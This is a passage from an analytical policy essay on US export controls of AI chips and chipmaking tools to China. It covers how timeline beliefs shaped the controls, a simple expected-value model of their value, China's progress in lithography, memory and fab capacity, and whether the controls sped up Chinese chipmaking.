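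Lobbying had a clear influence too. Huang argued for sales, had access to the president and got much of what he wanted, though not permission to sell the Blackwell. Beliefs about timelines may still have mattered, because officials who already doubt that AGI is close, as Sacks did, are easier to persuade. Trump also seems to have been sceptical, at least about the dangers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" that month, then later signed a safety accord with the heads of AI companies. Neither action shows when he expects transformative AI.

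The November 2026 shift in forecasts came too late to have prompted the new rule. The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward on 10 November, six days before BIS filed a long, technical document that was already overdue. Amodei called for tighter controls in September, and officials may have listened, but there is no public evidence that they did. The scandal fits the timing of the rule much better.

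Officials in both administrations cited military concerns throughout the period. These concerns justify some controls on any timeline, because better chips already help with weapons design, surveillance and cyberattacks. They explain why neither president has been willing to let China buy every chip, but not why Trump approved the H200, which is more useful for all those purposes than the H20 his administration had restricted eight months earlier.

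Beliefs about timelines therefore probably had a moderate influence on the later Biden rules and a small one on Trump's. They affected how much officials were willing to sacrifice for a lead and how worried they were about selling chips, but trade talks, lobbying and scandal usually determined what happened and when. Internal documents could change this conclusion, since officials may have been more open about AGI in private than in public. Buchanan, for example, gave his forecast only after he had left government.

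## How the value of a control depends on when transformative AI arrives

A new export control takes time to affect AI systems, and much longer if it covers chipmaking tools rather than chips. A control that takes five years to work is of little use to someone who expects transformative AI in two, but it may be the best one available to someone who expects it in fifteen. ICLE mentions that some critics of chip controls want stricter tool controls, but its two scenarios don't specify a delay for either kind of control.

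### From a rule to its effect on AI

Erich Grunewald estimated in his 2025 exchange with David Manheim that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install finished chips, then another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. The total is 12 to 30 months, which Grunewald rounded to one or two years. Running an existing model skips the second step, so within a year a shortage of chips can limit how widely people use AI.

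Tool controls take longer to have an effect because a fab can keep using the machines it already has. They hold the fab back when it tries to expand or move to a newer node. The Dutch government blocked sales of EUV machines to China in 2019, and Grunewald thought the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023. He expected a tool control adopted in 2025 to reduce chip output in the late 2020s and to affect AI systems one or two years later, around 2030.

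He placed high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software in between. A memory ban can reduce Huawei's output as soon as its stocks run low. Losing design software mainly hurts the next chip, which Grunewald estimated takes one and a half to two years to design. Manheim thought it took longer, since Nvidia's public plans already ran to late 2028.

Manheim accepted Grunewald's dates but rejected his conclusion. Grunewald argued that an effect around 2030 mattered even on fairly short timelines, because at the time Daniel Kokotajlo expected superhuman AI coders in 2029 and Eli Lifland expected them in the early 2030s. Manheim replied that people with such forecasts expect the decisive events to be under way by 2030, so a change in chip supply that only begins that year comes too late.

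That reply is stronger now than when he made it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, while a tool control adopted today would, with the same five-year delay, start to affect AI systems around the end of 2031. But later chip supply would be irrelevant only if the superhuman researchers' first few years of work decided the contest, and China would still need chips in 2032 to run AI across its economy and armed forces. The reply also doesn't apply to tool controls that are already several years old. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC.

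The same article finds that by July 2025 the supposedly slow tool controls had severely limited China's chip output, while the supposedly fast chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. This may not contradict Grunewald, because the EUV ban was already six years old and had no gaps, whereas Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. China also imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Counted from October 2023, Grunewald's 12 to 30 months end between October 2024 and April 2026, so July 2025 was early to judge. The shortage may have affected running models first, as he would have predicted. After releasing R1, DeepSeek restricted access to the service that lets other companies' software use its models, and AI Frontiers presumes that it lacked the chips to meet demand.

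Relaxing a control also takes time to have an effect. Seven months after President Trump approved H200 sales, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne. US security reviews and Chinese import rules caused much of the delay. Grunewald's figure of 6 to 12 months for buying and installing chips applies to a buyer who doesn't have to wait for two governments.

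Controls on remote access probably act fastest, because they cut off a developer's rented chips at once. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The November rule's 90-day grace period ends in February, so the effects could appear in Chinese releases during 2027, which is soon enough to matter on almost any forecast of when transformative AI arrives.

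### An illustrative model

A short calculation shows how these delays combine with beliefs about timelines. Divide the future into three periods: before 2030, 2030 to 2035, and after 2035. For each one, multiply the probability that transformative AI arrives then by the amount of compute the control takes away from China in that period, measured in percentage points of the world total. Then add the three results:

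value = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃

Here p is the probability of arrival and c is the number of points removed. A negative c means China ends up with more compute than it would have had without the control, because the control sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. The total is the expected reduction in China's share when transformative AI arrives.

All the effects below are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves. Suppose that chip controls remove 10 points before 2030 and 6 points from 2030 to 2035, then backfire and add 5 points to China's share after 2035. Someone with short timelines might put 60% on the first period, 30% on the second and 10% on the third. Someone with long timelines might put 10%, 30% and 60%. The controls are then worth:

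- short timelines: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−5) = 7.3
- long timelines: 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × (−5) = −0.2

A ten-point effect is large but not absurd. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the January 2026 rule would let Nvidia and AMD sell China about 890,000 chips of the H200's class. That is nearly 6% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide that month, and the estimate excludes Nvidia's best chips. IAPS also calculates that these sales would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level. That increase implies a starting level of no more than about 350,000 H100-equivalents, so the projection probably covers one year's new chips rather than everything China owns.

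With these figures, the model reproduces the usual claim that the controls are valuable if transformative AI comes soon and slightly harmful if it comes late. The table adds two variations. In the first, chip controls still remove 2 points after 2035. In the second, a new tool control removes nothing before 2030, 6 points in the middle period and 4 points after it.

| Control | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 | Value on short timelines | Value on long timelines |
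|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls that backfire late | +10 | +6 | −5 | 7.3 | −0.2 |
| Chip controls that still work late | +10 | +6 | +2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| New tool controls | 0 | +6 | +4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

### The late effect of chip controls

Changing the late effect from −5 to +2 raises the total only from 7.3 to 8.0 under short timelines, but it turns a small loss into a substantial gain under long ones. The case against chip controls under long timelines therefore depends on whether and how much they strengthen China after 2035.

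On long timelines, the first two periods contribute 2.8 points whatever happens later, so the total turns negative only if the controls backfire by eventually adding more than about 4.7 points to China's share. On short timelines, they would have to add 78 points. The risk of backfiring therefore matters little to someone who expects transformative AI soon, but more than anything else in the model to someone who expects it late.

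The evidence on the late effect is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in total computing power up to 2027. This is evidence against the controls backfiring, but it does not show whether they will after 2035.

Brookings argued in February 2026 that looser chip controls make sense if superintelligence isn't imminent. In the model, a late date supports that conclusion only if the late effect is also large and negative, or if the costs of controls outweigh their benefit. The article says that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place, but that doesn't establish how much compute China would have. If China bought nothing from Nvidia and had less compute than if it had bought freely, the late effect would be positive even though Nvidia had lost the market. The article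 also relied on the premise that AI progress had reached a plateau, but progress has accelerated since the summer.

### Why tool controls follow a different pattern

The new tool controls, by contrast, are worth nearly twice as much on long timelines as on short ones, because they take effect late but then keep working. The zero in the first column comes from the delay Grunewald describes. The positive figure after 2035 is based on the assumption that China will find the machines harder to replace than the chips. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* gives some support for this, since ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market. Grunewald went further and thought that controls could affect China's access to compute well into the 2030s, or even the 2040s.

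So the usual claim applies much better to chip controls than to new tool controls. This helps explain why some critics who focus on the long term don't oppose all controls. ITIF (2025) credits the Biden administration with getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced tools, which it considers a far more effective way to slow China than broad bans on chips. That position is consistent for anyone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive in later years.

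In the model, chip controls and new tool controls both remove 6 points in the middle period, so which is worth more depends only on the first and last periods. If chip controls backfire late, they are still worth more than new tool controls whenever the chance of arrival before 2030 is at least nine-tenths of the chance of arrival after 2035. If chip controls keep working, the chance of arrival before 2030 needs to be only a fifth of the chance of arrival after 2035. A government has to make this comparison when there is a limit to how much it can ask of its allies at once.

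Amodei wants to stop sales of chipmaking tools as well as chips. Someone with a forecast like his might put 90% on transformative AI arriving before 2030, 8% on the middle period and 2% on the last. Under that forecast, chip controls are worth about 9.4 points even if they backfire, and new tool controls about 0.6. New tool controls would mainly help if transformative AI arrived later than this person expects. That may be a good reason to adopt them, but the argument that transformative AI is close does little to support them.

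### What the sum leaves out

The model does not include costs. A tool control worth 2.2 points may not justify a quarrel with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and a chip control worth 7.3 points may still cost American companies more in lost sales than some people think it is worth. Costs also arrive at different times. Nvidia wrote down its unsold H20s almost immediately, whereas a new tool control would cost ASML sales for years before it affected AI.

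It also counts every percentage point as equally useful, regardless of when it comes or how anyone uses it. Manheim would give the last column much less weight, because he expects AI to spread between countries before any lead in compute becomes decisive. That would make a late backfire less harmful and a late success less valuable. Amodei would give the first column more weight, because he thinks an early lead can help produce a later one.

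Barath Harithas would object to measuring controls in points, because he argues in a paper for CSIS that China needs only enough compute for one leading laboratory. If he is right, removing 10 points before 2030 might achieve very little, and removing fewer points later could achieve much more. The value of chip controls would then follow a pattern closer to the one the table gives for tools, and long timelines would be a reason to keep the chip controls.

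The values of different controls also can't simply be added together. AI Frontiers argues that restrictions on tools have kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips, because SMIC can't make enough of its own. If so, some of the model's 10 points for chip controls are due to the 2019 EUV ban. A chip ban hurts most when the buyer has no substitute, and earlier tool controls are one reason China still lacks one. By the same reasoning, weak tool controls would make the chip controls more likely to backfire later.

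China's reactions could change the probabilities as well as the effects. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman suggest that Beijing will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is advancing and how hard it is to catch up. American controls affect how hard catching up looks, and might persuade Beijing either to settle for imitation or to spend more on its own chips.

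Sullivan and Feldman organise their argument by scenario rather than by date. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay limited and uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them. If AI stays limited but the other two conditions hold, they still find the controls valuable for slowing China down. If China builds its own supply of good chips, they consider chip controls "essentially useless", even if superintelligence is coming.

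Transformative AI could arrive late and China could still lack good substitutes for the controlled technology. For example, transformative AI could take 15 years while China needs 20 to develop EUV lithography. ICLE's long scenario leaves out this case because it assumes that a late date and successful Chinese substitution go together. Two people who agree on the date can also disagree about the controls if only one of them expects China to have good substitutes by then.

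### Changing a control later

The calculation assumes that the United States keeps any control it adopts, whatever happens. In practice, governments revise their rules, and being able to do so is itself valuable. ICLE recommends flexible controls with regular reassessment, and warns that fixed ones could become irrelevant or counterproductive. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan for the world they think most likely, test each policy against the most dangerous ones, and identify which policies they could reverse if their forecast proved wrong.

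Suppose the United States could lift its chip controls early enough to prevent the late backfire, changing its value from −5 to zero. On long timelines, the controls would then be worth 2.8 points instead of −0.2, a gain of 3 points. On short timelines, the gain would be only half a point. If lifting the controls undid only half of the harm, they would be worth 1.3 points on long timelines. The ability to lift them is therefore most valuable to the people who are most doubtful about the controls, provided that lifting them does undo the damage.

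The H200 sales suggest that relaxing export controls may not undo the long-term harm they cause by encouraging China to replace American technology. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that selling the chips helps Chinese developers train leading models in the short term without altering that effort. If so, the United States gives up part of the controls' early benefit without reducing the later harm. A better offer might have done more, but an American offer in 2035 would probably change less, because Chinese chipmakers will have more factories, engineers and customers by then.

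The opposite plan is to sell chips now and tighten the controls when transformative AI looks close. This avoids lost sales if AI develops slowly. But chips already sold would keep working, and given the delays Grunewald describes, officials would have to recognise at least a year ahead that transformative AI was coming, then act at once. Forecasters may not give them that much warning. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his forecast at least a year earlier between August and November 2026.

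Waiting is even less practical with controls on chipmaking tools, because a government would need about five years' notice. If it wants these controls to matter in the early 2030s, it has to adopt them now, before it can know whether it will need them. It can lift them later if they prove unnecessary, but by then China may have spent heavily on replacements.

Remote access is easier to withdraw or restore. Rented chips stay in data centres outside China, and the United States can cut off large customers within months. A government unsure about timelines could therefore let Chinese companies rent advanced chips but not buy them. This would preserve some influence over those companies and some of the revenue, and give them less reason to switch to Huawei. However, the companies could use the rented chips to train better models, which they would keep after losing access. The November rule blocks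 most of this access for large customers, but BIS could restore it by approving licences, without writing a new rule.

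## How soon China can make its own advanced AI chips

ICLE assumed that China could replace foreign AI chips within ten years, and Wildeford thought it would need until about 2035. More careful estimates separately consider how soon China can print the logic dies, make the memory, and run enough factories. By these estimates, China is years closer to self-sufficiency in memory than in lithography.

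### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest lines a lithography machine can print in one exposure depend on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k reflects how well the rest of the process works. Immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With 193-nanometre light and a good k of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so a single pass can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres apart. A 7 nm process needs some lines 40 nanometres apart or less, so SMIC has to print those layers in several passes.

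TSMC began selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2018, so the method works, but SMIC is much slower at it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors, while similar processes at TSMC take about three. With a longer cycle, engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has worked, though monthly output doesn't fall once the production line is full.

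SMIC also loses many chips to defects, and large dies suffer most. A common formula is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. By the same calculation, so would about 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The smaller dies would therefore give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer, which is probably why it accepted a slower chip.

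TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined the Kirin 9030, a phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. The paper judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is using N+3 for the Ascend 950 anyway. The Ascend 950's smaller dies seem to have made that possible, though probably at a high cost per chip.

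SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. The limit is more economic than physical, because more lithography passes could print finer patterns, but each pass lowers throughput and raises costs.

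Huawei hopes to compensate for its less dense manufacturing process by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54% more transistors per unit of area in its first folded phone chip, due in 2026, and plans a folded Ascend AI chip in 2030. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. On Epoch AI's figures, about half of the stacks built from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those built from 800 mm² dies. Nvidia also expects to stack logic in 2028, using a much denser process than Huawei's.

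### China's own DUV machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on imported ASML machines. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion DUV machines. The company, Shanghai Aishengna, had delivered its first five machines by the end of that month, and Chinese fabs are now testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

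Five machines are too few to call "mass production". ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Aishengna plans about 20 for 2027, but late Japanese components have already limited this year's output. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with several (multi-patterning). Its maker hasn't published its speed or how accurately it aligns one exposure with the next, both of which matter a great deal for multi-patterning.

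The bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years (2028 to 2031), according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) gives 2032 to 2038 for the harder milestone of fabs using domestic DUV machines to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale.

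The later forecast is based on ASML's history. One calculation equates a Chinese prototype from 2025 with ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML took another 8 years to produce a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production 3 years after that. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and begin commercial production in 2036. The wider range comes from a second calculation, which measures how long the whole industry needed and counts that time for China from 2002 or 2011.

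One company's history is weak evidence, and China could move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, some used to work for ASML, and the state is paying much of the cost. But ASML could test its machines with the world's best chipmakers, while Chinese fabs have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's produce more working chips. AI Futures Project thinks a fab's willingness to use a new machine for real production is much better evidence of progress than an announcement. By that standard, the five machines now in testing are a modest advance.

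China can also still import some ASML machines capable of making 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would stop companies from selling immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies, including SMIC, and from servicing the ones they already have. If it passed and US allies adopted the same restrictions, China would need its own DUV machines just to maintain its current output.

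### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

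The optics are the hardest part to copy. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including glass, so the machine has to focus it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. ASML buys the mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to get anything comparable.

The light source is also far behind. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source built mostly from Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. According to James, a research group in Harbin has a source that produces about 100 watts, and the sources in ASML's production machines produce 600. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so the exposure itself would take about 40 times as long at 15 watts as at 600.

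ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed in 2019. If China also took 18 years from its 2025 prototype, it would produce commercial chips in 2043. AI Futures Project thinks the Chinese prototype is closer to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which implies commercial 5 nm production between 2037 and 2039. Its industry-wide method gives 2038 to 2044. UBS and the experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* also think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. One of those experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the US that its restrictions are pointless.

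These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a prototype could print a working chip in 2030 and its successors could still need most of the 2030s to become fast and reliable enough for a factory. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who is more optimistic about China, predicted in March 2026 that it would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's machines were at that stage from 2006 to 2019.

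All the later dates are based on engineers working at roughly ASML's pace. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it could speed up much of this research, in China as well as elsewhere, although testing mirrors, materials and wafers would still take time. Forecasts for the late 2030s are therefore more reliable if AI progresses slowly.

### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT already makes ordinary memory chips only a couple of years behind the leaders. To make HBM, it has to thin those chips, run thousands of vertical connections through them and stack them without ruining any layer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the main limit on Chinese AI chip production and forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

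A year later, Epoch AI reached a similar figure, estimating that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has also told some customers to find their own memory for its upcoming Ascend 960DT chip.

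Huawei has partly designed around the HBM shortage. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. This gives it only half the 910C's bandwidth, so Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process many tokens together during prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory. Huawei keeps its HBM for another version, the 950DT, which generates the answer one token at a time.

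China's memory should improve faster than its lithography. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026.

But Nvidia's chips are also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage on that measure to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying that advantage by the memory gap gives Nvidia about 200 times the compute that Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028. China could fix most of its memory problem by then and remain far behind, because its logic dies would still be much weaker.

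### Factory capacity

SMIC can probably make as many AI chips as Huawei can equip with memory. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's output at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's plans for 2026 include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two logic dies. Roughly 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 35% of them work, Huawei gets about 25 chips per wafer and needs around 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's 2026 capacity. Even with a yield of 10%, it would need about a fifth of that capacity.

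This estimate ignores packaging losses, and Huawei has to share the capacity. SMIC also makes phone chips, which are smaller and more profitable. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei is adding two fabs of its own. Logic capacity could become the main limit once CXMT makes much more HBM, or sooner if the United States also stopped ASML from servicing SMIC's machines.

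### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire combined the quality and quantity of each company's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations published it in December 2025, soon after President Trump approved H200 sales.

To compare chip quality, McGuire used the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, measured by total processing performance, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's chips for 2026 would be slower than its 910C. McGuire suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC might have made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascends. The first chip on Huawei's roadmap that would be better than Nvidia's H200 was the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027.

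For quantity, McGuire used a median case and a generous one with twice as many Huawei chips:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, generous case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

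In the median case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1%. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 100 times as many chips by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If a 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5, Huawei's output in the generous case rises from about 620,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 2 million in 2027. The falling share matters most if the outcome depends on who has more compute, but the tripling of output matters more if Harithas is right that China needs only enough compute for one leading laboratory.

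McGuire also modelled sales of 3 million H200s to China in 2026, which would have been about 9% of the compute Nvidia produced that year. China would not have been able to make that much compute itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split between four Chinese companies, the chips could have filled four data centres, each nearly three times as powerful as the largest then running. Actual sales were far below 3 million. But IAPS thought the January rule would permit about 890,000, and even that would roughly equal Huawei's output for 2026.

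SemiAnalysis was much more optimistic about Huawei's logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 older 910Bs, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 Ascends because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but would make fewer than a million without more foreign HBM.

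Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026 support McGuire's main conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so McGuire's generous assumption for that year was about right. Its estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which is halfway between McGuire's two cases and in line with Huawei's expectations as reported by The Wall Street Journal. That is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or just under 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

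SemiAnalysis was right about domestic memory but underestimated how well Huawei could manage without it. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are 950PRs with the slower memory, and most of the rest use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. US officials' forecasts were further off, one too low and another too high. Jeffrey Kessler said China would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Huawei made about four times as many. Officials reportedly expected Huawei to make a few million 910Cs in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates 430,000.

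*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved the planned release of the Ascend 960's training version forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

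Chinese companies have now trained several large models without Nvidia chips, including Zhipu's GLM-5. The delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese AI chips in June 2026, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), which draws on China's state-run Global Times. ByteDance has also completed the main training stage of Seed-OSS on domestic chips.

In early December, China Telecom released Xing 4.1 Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters. China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and Huawei's MindSpore software for everything from initial training to inference. That cluster has the same peak speed as about 6,300 H100s, which is three times what DeepSeek used for V3 but a small fraction of the largest American clusters. China Telecom adapted the model and the training system to the chip, which raised training throughput by 15–30%.

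DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but failed even with help from Huawei engineers and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, less than the 77% its peak speed suggests. Estimates of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents are therefore probably too high.

CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* finds that software is still one reason developers prefer Nvidia for training. Programmers also have to deal with many incompatible Chinese chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is trying to solve this with FlagOS, which lets a model run on 35 chips from 21 manufacturers.

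Some developers now complain more about the quantity of chips. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, said in December that a lack of compute had been the biggest constraint on its M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100. LongCat and Xing show that Chinese chips can train large models, so the effectiveness of the controls increasingly depends on China being unable to make enough of those chips.

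### Estimated lead times

Memory is the only major hardware bottleneck that China has a good chance of easing substantially before 2030. Domestic DUV machines could start to matter in the early 2030s, but domestic EUV machines probably won't until after 2035. These dates support Wildeford's guess about when China might catch up in chipmaking, and suggest that ICLE's estimate of ten years may be slightly too short. Chinese chips will keep improving, but if transformative AI arrives before 2030, Huawei will probably still be far behind Nvidia.

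| Bottleneck | State in late 2026 | Estimated date of progress | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Little or no Chinese production in volume | Large-scale production by 2028, but still far less than Nvidia's supply | Epoch AI |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | About 60,000 wafers a month, probably enough for now | 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 | Patel and colleagues |
| High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | Five machines in testing | 2028–2031 | UBS, reported by TrendForce |
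| Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines | None | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | Light, but no reported chips | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 | People close to the project, quoted by Reuters |
| Large-scale 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines | None | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |
| Stacked logic in AI chips | Planned for phone chips first | 2030 | Huawei's roadmap, reported by Epoch AI |
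| Training software | Usable with effort, years behind CUDA | No dated estimate | Epoch AI |

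## Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Critics who say the controls sped up China's chip industry have to show that it is more advanced today than it would be if the United States had kept selling it chips and tools. Progress at Huawei and SMIC doesn't show this by itself. Researchers can only estimate how the industry would have developed without the controls, for example from China's plans and growth before they began, or by comparing products the United States restricted with similar ones it didn't.

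The controls could also make China's industry more independent without making it more capable. A fab that replaces a good American machine with a worse Chinese one depends less on foreign suppliers but, at least for a while, makes fewer working chips. Much of the evidence that the controls sped up China's chip industry is about independence rather than capability.

### Market share and output

Chinese companies now sell a larger share of the AI chips bought in China, and this is the usual evidence that the controls sped up the country's chip industry. But that share rises whenever imports fall, even if Chinese factories don't make any more chips. The table shows an invented market that starts with 80 foreign chips and 20 Chinese ones.

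| | Foreign chips | Chinese chips | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a ban | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Ban, Chinese output unchanged | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Ban, Chinese output doubles | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| No ban, Chinese output doubles anyway | 80 | 40 | 33% |

In the second row, the Chinese share has more than doubled, but China has 60 fewer chips and its industry is no bigger. The last two rows show that if Chinese output would have doubled anyway, the ban caused none of the growth, even though the share is twice as high with the ban as without it.

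凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. If Nvidia had shipped as many as the year before and nothing else had changed, Huawei's share of the market would have been about 23% instead of 28%. Huawei therefore gained share partly because imports fell and partly because its own shipments nearly doubled.

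American policy wasn't the only reason Nvidia sold less in China. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) also mentions Beijing's promotion of local chips and its approval process for imports. Protection from competition may not explain Huawei's growth either, since Nvidia's worldwide revenue has doubled in a year without it. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier, as one would expect in an AI boom.

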